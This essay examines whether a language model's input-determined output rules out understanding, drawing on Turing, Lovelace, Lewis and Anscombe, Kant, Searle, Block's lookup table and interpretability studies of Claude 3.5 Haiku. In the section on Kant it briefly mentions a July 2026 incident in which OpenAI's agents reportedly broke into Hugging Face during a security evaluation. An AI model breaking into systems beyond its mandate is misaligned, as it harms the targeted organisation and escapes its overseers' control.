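In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied how far a prompt can steer a model, using methods that engineers use to control aircraft and power stations. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. A program then searched for a string of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most probable next token. They tested three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

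The program succeeded over 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually followed in Wikipedia, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely. When the target could be any token, however unlikely, the program succeeded 46 per cent of the time with Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens still became the most likely after four or fewer tokens were added, and within this group a token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long the added string had to be.

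These percentages are minimum values, because a search can fail even when a suitable string exists. Bhargava and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far added tokens can change the output of a single attention layer. The layer's output mixes a contribution from the fixed passage with one from the added tokens. If the passage moves the output far enough from the target, a given number of added tokens cannot bring it back. The limit rises in proportion to the number of added tokens.

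The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary conversation. It covered one token at a time, under greedy decoding, and the strings came from a program that could combine tokens no person would think of. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether every output of a network has an input that produces it. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it shows that this is almost always true of the building blocks of modern models. But a building block's inputs can be any lists of numbers, while a prompt can supply only the lists that tokens produce.

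In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to everyday use. They treat a dialogue as a process in which the user tries to steer a measurable property of the reply, such as its length or formality, to a chosen value. A value is reachable from a given opening if some input produces it. A model is controllable over a range of values if the user can reach all of them from every opening, which is a much stronger requirement.

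Instead of searching for the best prompt, they draw prompts at random and record the results. A formula tells them how many they need. If a property has N possible values, and they want to find every value that occurs with a probability of at least p, with a risk of failure no greater than δ, it is enough to draw m prompts, where m is at least N and

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

The formula gives 528 prompts for ten values, a probability of 1 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent. It can be used without knowing the model's weights or design. Cheng and colleagues call controllability "surprisingly fragile". They found that models were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied widely with the model and the task.

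This is consistent with the high figures of 2023, because a peculiar string of tokens may still produce a value that never turns up among 528 ordinary prompts. The older study shows that short strings can strongly influence the next token, but people who write normal requests shouldn't count on having that much influence, as the newer study shows.

In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the US Copyright Office found that prompts alone generally do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Even a user who can reproduce an output exactly, by recording the seed and the other settings, did not choose its wording.

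## Whether a determined output rules out understanding

The second premise of the argument from determination, that output fixed by the input does not show understanding, is much older than language models. In 1842 Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, described the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, the English version of his article, begins by dividing mathematical work into two parts. One is mechanical and follows "precise and invariable laws", so physical objects can carry it out. The other needs reasoning and belongs to the understanding.

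The translator, the mathematician Ada Lovelace, added her own commentary in *Notes by the Translator* (1843). She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The University of Oslo Library places the remark in Note G, where she adds that the engine can follow analysis but has "no power of anticipating" mathematical truths.

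Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, replied to several versions of Lovelace's remark. One version is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing answered that no one can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Another is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He thought the objection came from assuming that a mind which has a fact immediately has all its consequences too, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. If that assumption were true, there would be no merit in working out consequences, and a machine that did so would add nothing to what its programmer already knew.

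Surprise is poor evidence of understanding, since the weather also surprises people. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester that returned a number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the next one. The program was deterministic but unpredictable in practice, and it presumably understood nothing.

Turing's remarks on learning are more useful. He proposed to build a simple "child machine" and teach it, and he expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside. Such a machine follows its rules to a result that nobody knew how to specify. Turing thought a machine could learn even if fixed rules described everything it would ever do, because learning changes only lesser rules that are temporarily valid. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. Training a language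 model has the same structure, because a fixed procedure adjusts the weights and nobody chooses them individually.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing granted that a programmed computer's behaviour is "completely determined" and that a machine can do only what people order it to do. But he added that people can give an order without knowing its consequences, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not expected, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. He considered making a machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, to give it the appearance of free will, but concluded that this would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

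### An answer that understanding fixes

Someone who understands multiplication can work out 17 times 23 by adding 340 (17 times 20) and 51 (17 times 3). She will answer 391 today and again tomorrow, while someone who doesn't understand multiplication might give a different answer each day. Her understanding makes her answer depend more closely on the question. This one case is enough to refute the strong form of the second premise, that a fixed output always rules out understanding.

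A fixed answer neither rules out understanding nor proves it. A woman who understands multiplication will reliably say "391" when asked for 17 times 23, but so will a man who says "391" in reply to everything. If the question changes to 17 times 24, she will say "408" and he will still say "391".

The premise can also be read more weakly, as saying that a fixed output is no evidence of understanding. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to know how to multiply or to be guessing among a hundred plausible numbers. A pupil who can multiply always gives the right answer, 391, and a guesser gives it one time in a hundred. After one correct answer, the odds that the pupil can multiply are 100 to 1. If pupils who could multiply were right only 60 per cent of the time, the odds would be only 60 to 1. So a closer tie between question and answer makes the answer better evidence. The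 answer is no evidence if a rival explanation makes it equally likely, for example that the pupil learnt this one sum by heart.

That is why examiners ask further questions. Turing describes an oral examination, which he says is used to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary candidate has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and she replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but she points out that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day, she replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. The examiner doesn't learn whether she could have answered differently, and her replies are impressive because metre and sense leave her little choice.

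The woman who says 391 could have refused to answer, as a defender of the premise can point out, but her understanding of arithmetic doesn't depend on that. An exam candidate who is so eager to pass that she would never refuse a question understands no less arithmetic than one who might. A type of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969 shows this more clearly. Suppose someone has hidden a device in the woman's brain that would make her say "391" if she were about to refuse. She doesn't refuse, so the device never operates, and she works out the sum as usual. She could not have given any other answer, but she understands the sum just as well as she would have without the device.

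A better objection is that she sees why 391 is right. This is a real requirement, and it excludes the pupil who learnt the answer by heart, but it differs from the requirement in the premise. Someone who follows a proof and sees why its conclusion holds usually cannot believe the opposite, so seeing why an answer is right reduces the number of answers she can sincerely give. A critic who makes this objection must show that a language model does not see why its answers are right, and the fact that its input determines them does not help to show this.

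Arithmetic might be a special case, because most questions have more than one good answer. If a man asks a friend what to give his grandmother for her birthday, the friend might suggest a scarf, a photograph or a trip to the sea. She uses her understanding of the question to rule out unsuitable gifts, such as a motorcycle, and then chooses among the rest by taste, habit or chance. She has real freedom in that last step, but so would someone who picked blindly from the same short list, because the step that took understanding was making the list.

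### Causes and grounds

An older argument raises the same suspicion about human thought. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in *Possible Worlds* (1927) that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. He would then also have no reason to believe that his brain was made of atoms. C. S. Lewis developed the idea in *Miracles* (1947) into an argument against naturalism, the view that nothing exists besides nature:

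1. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every belief.
2. If irrational causes fully explain a belief, nobody has good reason to hold it.
3. Naturalism is itself a belief, so if it is true, nobody has good reason to hold it.

The second step has some intuitive appeal. Most people would discount a man's opinion that black dogs are dangerous if they learnt he held it only because one had bitten him as a child.

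The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis in a paper she read to Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. She objected that he had confused irrational causes with merely non-rational ones. Prejudice and wishful thinking are irrational causes, and they often produce false beliefs, so it is reasonable to distrust a belief that comes from them. The motions of atoms are non-rational causes, and they occur in good and bad reasoning alike, so they give no reason to distrust any particular belief. She also separated the causes of a belief from its grounds, since the word "because" can introduce either. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever happened in the arguer's nerve cells.

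Lewis rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition, contrasting "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", which gives a cause, with "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", which gives a ground. He still worried that if causes are enough to produce a belief, its grounds seem to make no difference to whether anyone holds it. A naturalist can answer that recognising the grounds is one of the causes. When the woman multiplies 17 by 23 by adding 340 and 51, the process in her brain produces 391, and it would have produced 408 if the question had been 17 times 24. A full physical account of that process would still be an account of her doing the sum. Haldane gave up his own version of the argument in 1954.

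People who say that a language model is "only statistics" often reason as Lewis first did. They explain the output completely by probabilities learnt from text and conclude that reasons play no part in it. Brette, for instance, objects on his website to people who compare chatbots to interns. He describes chatbots as statistical models of text, which deal with what is written in their database and not with truth.

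Anscombe's reply applies to language models, but only to the validity of what they write. A reader can check each line of a model's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the probability the model gave each token has no bearing on whether the proof works. But a valid proof does not show that the model understands it, since a photocopier can also produce one. Lewis's later question is more relevant to understanding, because it asks whether the grounds make any difference to what the model concludes. People can test this, for example by changing a number in a problem or planting a mistake in a proof and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes accordingly. Describing the model's workings as statistics does not settle the result in advance, just as describing a person as atoms does not.

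Anscombe's reply doesn't address one part of Brette's complaint. A model will tend to reproduce mistakes that are common in its training text, and this kind of cause is much more like the bite from the black dog than like the motions of atoms. That is a good reason to distrust a model on subjects that people often get wrong, but it doesn't show that every determined output lacks understanding, and it applies equally to a person who has read the same books.

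### Kant's turnspit

Followers of Immanuel Kant have a deeper reason for accepting the second premise. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant contrasts the senses, which receive material, with the understanding, which actively brings that material under concepts. He calls this activity spontaneity. On this view, judging that 17 times 23 is 391 is something a thinker does and can be held accountable for, so an answer that merely happens in her, as a hiccup does, is not a judgement.

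Kant applied a similar standard to action in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). Some philosophers held that a person acts freely as long as the causes of the action lie inside him. Kant called this a "wretched subterfuge" and said that a person free only in that sense would have the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat, which also moves by itself once wound up. The comparison fits a language model easily, with training and the prompt as the winding. According to e-flux (2026), philosophers since Descartes have used machines to distinguish determination from freedom and automatic operation from rational thought. That habit may partly explain why the second premise seems obvious to so many people.

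The philosopher Sasha Mudd takes up Kant's contrast in a 2026 essay for Aeon, which Science and Culture Today quotes at length. She had heard a computer scientist tell an audience that language models optimise and get better at it with experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd sees this as David Hume's view that people use reason only to find the means to ends set by desire. Kant held that people can also use reason to ask whether an end is worth pursuing. A merely mechanical being, Mudd writes, is "pushed forward and determined by prior states", while a rational being can act for the sake of a future that exists only in its imagination, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law. She sees Hume's view again in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

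Her contrast combines two separable claims, that a rational being can question its ends and that earlier states do not determine what it does. A person who decides to repair a friendship has to imagine it repaired, and that imagining is an earlier state that leads to the action. So the ability to act for an imagined future doesn't obviously require freedom from prior causes. Pursuing a bad end ruthlessly also doesn't mean that a system understands nothing, since a burglar may understand locks very well.

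Kant thought that a person's behaviour could be predictable and still free. A few pages after the turnspit passage, he says that if we could see deeply enough into a person's way of thinking and knew everything that acted on him, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse of the sun or moon, and could still maintain that he was free. Kant located this freedom in the person as he is in himself, outside the order of causes that observers can study. A Kantian who accepts this needs some reason other than a model's fixed output for thinking that the model lacks spontaneity, because a person's conduct might be just as fixed.

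Some philosophers look for that reason in the nature of speech. They argue that speaking is a kind of action, because people talk to inform, persuade, warn or console. Acting requires an intention, and an intention requires a goal that belongs to the speaker. Living things have such goals, since even a single cell works to keep itself alive, but a watch or a language model has only the purposes that people give it. This difference affects how their errors can be explained. A tour guide who sends visitors down the wrong street may have made a mistake, or he may have wanted to get rid of them. A watch that shows the wrong time cannot have meant to mislead anyone, and on this view neither can a model.

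Several works of 2026 reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that to perform a speech act, a speaker must intend the listener to recognise it, and that this requires a theory of mind, which models lack. Models do fairly well on theory-of-mind tests, but Tiehen suggests that they use a different mechanism from humans. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* grants that chatbots adapt to what users write but denies that they reflect on their own norms and change their behaviour accordingly. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* describes models' statements as simulated assertions. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), by contrast, finds a limited resemblance between what models write and speech acts. It argues that each thing a model writes changes the conditions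 under which it writes the next, and that training may teach it what producing a phrase does as well as what the phrase means.

Requiring intentions for understanding can also lead to odd rankings. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, imagine a simple scripted program that phones a restaurant to book a table. It has a plan and sorts the replies it hears by what the other person wants. If intentions were the mark of understanding, this program would understand language better than a model that reads nearly as well as a person. A Kantian would answer that the plan is the programmer's, so the program has no intentions of its own. That answer is consistent, but it makes having intentions depend on where a goal comes from. A cell's drive to stay alive may be as much a product of chemistry as a watch's movement is of springs, yet the Kantian would still count the cell's goal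 as its own. These arguments may well show that models do not speak in the full sense, but none of them depends on the premise that a fixed output rules out understanding.

### Reasons and chance

Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. The idea is older than Kant. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza did not think free will was a power to have acted otherwise, as Engelsberg Ideas' *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI* explains. Many compatibilists today look instead at how a person responds to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose influential version appears in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), ask whether the process that led to an action would have let the person recognise and act on a good reason to do something else, had there been one. A shopkeeper who stays open late because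 he needs the money passes this test, since he would close if the building caught fire, but a man with a compulsion to wash his hands fails it because he would go on washing even if he had good reason to stop.

Whether a process responds to reasons depends on what it would do in other circumstances, so a deterministic process can respond to reasons as easily as any other. The woman who says 391 would give a different answer to a different sum, and would correct herself if someone pointed out a mistake. For language models too, it is more useful to check which changes to the prompt change the answer than to ask whether the prompt determines the output. A model that understands a question about primes should change its answer when a new number calls for a different one, and keep it when only the spelling changes.

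By this standard, the variation that researchers have measured in models' answers to the same prompt counts against the models. In tests by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o changed many of its answers in college mathematics from run to run. A mathematics teacher would take this as a sign of poor understanding, but if the second premise were true, the answers that changed would be the ones that left room for understanding. When Haase and colleagues banned colons, the ideas that followed were repetitive, which is also a sign that models respond to things that are not reasons.

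A Kantian will object that better sensors don't change what a turnspit is. The compatibilist can reply that the example persuades because a turnspit is so simple that it turns at the same speed whether the meat is raw or burnt. A device that noticed the burning, worked out the cause and explained it to the cook would be harder to dismiss, even though someone had still wound it up. This reply doesn't refute Kant, who thought that no amount of added machinery could produce freedom. But it does require the Kantian to say what the device lacks without just repeating that earlier states determined the result.

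Other philosophers and scientists deny that the universe is deterministic. In a 2026 article in the journal *Synthese*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell argue that modern physics offers no good evidence for determinism and a great deal against it. They also reject the common alternative of a deterministic world with some random events added. If they are right, the parallel with human thought cannot rely on a deterministic universe, which is the strongest form of its first premise.

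This does not support the second premise, because chance does not supply understanding. Suppose engineers take a model that uses a seed and replace its random number generator with a device that counts radioactive decays in a piece of radium. The weights and probabilities stay the same, but on the usual view of radioactive decay, nothing now fixes the output in advance. A critic whose only objection was that the model's output is determined would have to withdraw it, yet it would be very strange if the radium had given the model understanding.

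Chance can still be useful to something that thinks. Turing gives the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Trying the numbers in order from 51 reaches the only solution, 81, on the thirty-first attempt, while drawing them at random until one works takes about 149 attempts on average. Turing thought random search was better when a problem has many solutions, as he believed learning does. But either method has to check each number, for example by adding 8 and 1 to get 9 and squaring 9 to get 81. That check gives the same result every time, and without it the random numbers would be useless.

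In *Free Agents* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that physics leaves open part of what will happen in a brain, and that the organisation of the living creature, including its goals and reasons, helps to settle it. On his account, this openness allows the organisation to influence what the creature does, but the organisation, rather than chance, makes the action intelligent. A critic of language models could borrow this idea and argue that they are organised in the wrong way, but would then have to explain what is wrong with their organisation.

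### Ability, inner organisation and conscious grasp

How much a model lacks depends on what understanding is. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot, Z, that runs on ordinary hardware and matches or beats people on every language test anyone will ever devise, apparently without any conscious experience. Its code, weights and training data are all public. Goldstein and Stanovsky think researchers who disagree about whether Z understands are mostly using different definitions.

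On the first definition they consider, understanding is an ability, and a system understands a task if it performs it at least as well as a human expert. By this standard, chess programs understand chess, whether or not their moves are determined. Sahlgren and Carlsson add that understanding can involve various abilities. Somebody can show that he understands the word "door" by using it properly in sentences or by pointing to a door. He can also show it by opening the door when a person carrying a heavy load calls out "door!", whereas replying "yes, it is" would miss the point. A text-only model could have the first of these abilities and lack the others. The second premise is false by all these standards, because a determined system can meet or fail any of them.

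On a second account, which the philosopher Ned Block defended in 1981, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. Two systems could give identical answers, but one might be intelligent because it reasons its way to them, while the other only finds them in an enormous lookup table. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z could not be using such a table. The number of meaningful texts is unlimited and any hardware has finite memory, so a system that only stored answers would eventually fail. Their reply holds for Z because they have stipulated that it never fails. Real examiners ask a finite number of questions and have no such guarantee, so they have a reason to examine how a system works. But inputs fix the outputs of both the reasoner and the table, so determination can't be what makes one intelligent and the other not.

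The third account adds consciousness. On Goldstein and Stanovsky's second definition, a system understands a task only if it performs well and there is something it is like to be that system. Turing quotes the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who demanded in 1949 that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. This account comes closest to what people mean when they say the woman sees why 391 is right, but it is open to doubt. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, reports the philosopher Anders Søgaard's view that people often understand language unconsciously, as a driver may when obeying a road sign while thinking about dinner.

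The argument from determination is most likely to succeed on this third account, but it needs the extra premise that no determined process is conscious, which the definition does not supply. Anyone who adds that premise must also hold that human brains are not deterministic, or accept that people are not conscious. Alternatively, the definition could require that the thinker could have judged otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. The argument then works, but only because the definition already contains the conclusion, and the definition also implies that the woman with the device in her brain does not understand.

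### The Chinese room and the octopus

Two famous thought experiments against machine understanding do not depend on the second premise. They can seem to support it because both describe a system that produces suitable output by following patterns.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a manual in a language he knows. People outside pass him Chinese characters, which he can't read. He looks up their shapes in the manual, arranges other characters by following its instructions, and passes these out. A native speaker outside couldn't tell his replies from those of someone who knows Chinese, yet he understands none of it. Havlík explains that Searle concluded a computer has syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, but no semantics, the meanings of those symbols. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote a later statement in which Searle says that running a program is not enough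 for "consciousness or intentionality", where intentionality means the property of being about something.

Searle's Chinese room argument does not depend on the output being determined. If the manual listed six suitable replies to each message and Searle rolled a die to choose one, his output would no longer be fixed, but he would understand no more Chinese than before. If a woman who speaks Chinese took his place, and her brain were completely deterministic, her replies would be fixed, but Searle's argument gives no reason to deny that she would understand them. Searle believed that understanding comes from the particular causal powers of the brain, so his objection to computers was about the kind of causes at work in them.

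Havlík thinks that neural networks have weakened Searle's case. They recognise faces and write fluent text on ordinary digital computers, without anyone having programmed the rules, so abilities that Searle took to be biological are not. This is good evidence against Searle's claims about particular abilities such as recognising faces, but it has less force against the Chinese room argument, which already grants that the system's answers would be perfect. Havlík's other argument addresses the room more directly. He holds that even the most mechanical handling of symbols requires a system to identify each one as the symbol it is. He counts this as a minimal kind of meaning, and concludes that the gap between syntax and semantics is not absolute. A follower of Searle could answer that a vending machine identifies coins without knowing what money is.

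The octopus comes from a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, and Sahlgren and Carlsson retell the story. Two people communicate through an underwater cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. This works until the other person asks how to use some sticks to defend herself against a bear. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and has no useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They explain meaning in terms of what speakers intend to communicate.

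Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that an octopus that had heard only two people would fail, but they ask what would happen if it had also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for twenty years. It could then probably write sensibly about bears and sticks, though it still couldn't recognise either by sight. Whether that counts as understanding depends on which of these abilities one means by the word. More text would improve the octopus's answers without making them any less determined.

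In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus joins the conversation unprompted, because it is lonely. Sahlgren and Carlsson regard this motive as a flaw in the story, since an animal that wants company must already know something about communication. But the motive also gives the octopus the initiative that Tymes found missing in language models, and Bender and Koller still deny that it understands what it writes.

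## Stored answers and computed answers

Ned Block's lookup table is a clear example of a system whose input determines its output. He described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute a definition of intelligence that he had written himself as the best version of the idea behind the Turing test. In that test, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Under Block's definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

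A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large and clever team that lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and records the list on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team might answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the examiner's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth.

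Such a machine would pass an hour-long test on any subject, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun for that point in that conversation. Block compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on other people's intelligence. But a person answering by radio has to hear the question first, whereas Block's team finished its work before the test began.

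Block describes a second version that stores a tree instead of a list. Each possible remark from the examiner leads to a single reply, and each possible answer to that reply leads to another reply. The examiner's remarks therefore determine everything this version types, whereas the first version's output depends partly on chance. Block considers both equally unintelligent because he objects to the way they produce their replies. He calls this view psychologism.

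A critic of language models can make the same kind of objection, but the argument from determination then becomes a different argument:

1. A language model answers by retrieving stored answers.
2. Retrieving a stored answer does not show understanding.
3. So a language model's answers do not show understanding.

This version is better because its second premise is plausible and researchers can test the first by looking inside models. The parallel with humans is also weaker against it, because people plainly don't retrieve everything they say. Block considered the objection that humans might turn out to work like his machine, but he found it hard to believe that someone had long ago recorded both his argument and a critic's response and put them in the critic's brain.

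### Objections to Block's verdict

One objection is that Block's reasoning would deny intelligence to every machine, since people design them all. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have their own even though their parents worked hard to produce it. His machine has no such methods. Another objection is that his machine's tape runs out after an hour. Block replies that people have a time limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

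Some critics accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent", a word people normally apply based on what someone can do. Block answers with a story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own brilliantly against both. He does this by copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other. Most people would stop thinking of Jones as a chess genius when they learnt this, and they would not feel that they had changed the meaning of any word.

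McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a more serious objection. Suppose scientists had a computer program that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind accurately and was as intelligent as she is. Other software could convert it into a table covering one hour of conversation, without a team having to think up any replies. Programmers often speed up programs in a similar way, by computing results in advance. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program, just as intelligent but able to converse for only an hour. He thinks people dismiss the table because they picture a clerk who looks things up without understanding them, although no part of the machine corresponds to a clerk.

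If the program McDermott imagines can think, the replies in his table come from real thinking. The replies in Block's story do too, because the team does the thinking. The disagreement is over whether thinking done beforehand still counts as the machine's own when it produces the answer. Language models raise a similar problem, since much of their training text consists of answers people had already worked out.

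Block admits that he can't say what kind of processing intelligence requires. He says only that his machine lacks the necessary "richness", which may be related to general principles of learning and problem solving. His example therefore gives sufficient reason to deny that a lookup table is intelligent, but other systems might still lack intelligence for some other reason.

### Why no real model can be a complete table

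Block knew that his machine was far too big to build. He started from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumed that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition fails if it has any conceivable counterexample. He also suggested that if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head.

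This is a fair defence of an argument about a definition, but a claim about real language models has to respect the size of real computers. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and consider exchanges of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible exchanges is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ (10⁴·⁶⁹⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

A complete table needs an entry for every possible text. The largest models in the range that Millière and Buckner give have about a trillion weights. Even if each weight could somehow store a whole entry, the model could cover all 2.5 billion texts of two tokens, but not all 125 trillion texts of three tokens.

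Most of these exchanges are gibberish, and a table could leave them out, but a huge number would remain. If English carries about 5 bits of information per word, there are about 2³⁷⁵⁰ (around 10¹¹²⁹) plausible texts of 750 words.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain if it had to obey the laws of physics. At 5 bits per word and 200 words a minute, speech carries about 17 bits per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so each extra second makes the table about a hundred thousand times bigger. The longest test the machine can pass is

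t = log₂(αr³) / β

where r is the radius of the store, β is the rate of speech in bits per second, and α is the density of storage, with the constant for the volume of a sphere included. Shieber generously assumed one bit per Planck volume, a volume vastly smaller than an atom. A store the size of the universe could then sustain 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times older, and so ten times larger in radius, would add only 0.6 seconds.

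Even 36.6 seconds is too long, because no signal could cross a store of that size in time to answer. If the store's size is limited to the distance light can travel during the test, the limit drops to about 27 seconds. At a more reasonable density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile could hold the answers for a test of 5.6 seconds.

A system that converses sensibly for several minutes on whatever subject the examiner picks must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. This conclusion about the system's inner workings rests on a fact about its size as well as on its behaviour. Some defenders of Turing's test wanted the definition of intelligence to require that a system give sensible replies without its resources growing exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that this requirement was a condition on the system's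 internal processing, so they had come round to his view.

### What a model can store

A model can still store many answers and use them whenever possible. People often ask the same questions, so a system that had stored answers to the most common ones would seem well informed until somebody asked it something unusual. Block suggested a hybrid machine that would do only as well as an ordinary, distractible person. It would combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned many of its users' remarks into questions.

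Millière and Buckner use Block's machine as a null hypothesis, an assumption to keep until the evidence refutes it. They have good reasons to start with it. Networks of this general kind can learn the labels of millions of items that researchers have labelled at random, which is possible only by memorizing them because there is no rule to discover. Lawsuits against OpenAI, including one from *The New York Times*, document cases in which its models reproduced long stretches of copyrighted text word for word. A model may also have seen a test's questions and answers during training. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student who finds the answer key on the internet, whose high mark is then weak evidence of his intelligence.

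A model can't keep all of its training text, however. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At 16 bits each, the weights can hold about 1.1 trillion bits. The text amounts to about 1.5 trillion words, or 7.5 trillion bits at Shieber's 5 bits per word. Even if the text were perfectly compressed and the weights stored nothing else, they could hold only about a seventh of it. Training therefore strongly favours learning regularities that cover many cases at once, but the model still has ample room to memorise particular passages.

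Millière and Buckner conclude that models can repeat large parts of their training text but can also combine patterns from it into new output. Researchers have to trace how a model computed a given answer to find out whether it repeated training text or combined patterns from it.

### Steps between the prompt and the answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to serve several unrelated purposes. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, therefore trained a substitute that imitates the model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or capital cities. They could then draw a diagram of which features influenced which for a given prompt.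 Because the substitute is an imitation, the diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model. They tested it by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

The model correctly continued the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A table would store "Austin" as the continuation of the whole sentence. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

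They then replaced the middle step. While the model was processing the sentence about Dallas, they swapped the Texas features for California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A stored answer to the original sentence would have no middle step to replace, so this is strong evidence that the model took two steps. But the diagram also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a remembered association at the same time.

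Combining stored facts is different from storing every combination, even though "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin" are themselves stored facts. Suppose a system has to answer ten questions about the state that contains each of 1,000 towns, such as its capital, governor and longest river. A table of every answer needs 10,000 entries. A system that first finds the state needs 1,000 facts about towns and 500 about the fifty states, and once it learns which state a new town is in, it can answer all ten questions. A person who has never thought about the capital of the state containing Dallas finds it in much the same way.

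The model also shared steps between languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. They had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength, so the experiment may not closely match what the model does by itself.

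The researchers also gave a model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, because it writes one token at a time. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the middle of the line changed as well as the last word, so that the line led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, chosen at random, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the new word in 70 per cent of cases.

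The model wrote the couplet about the rabbit by greedy decoding, so its weights and the prompt determined every word. The model selected one of those words seven words in advance, and that choice shaped the words leading up to it. Output can therefore be both determined and planned, at least if planning means choosing an end and adapting the steps to it.

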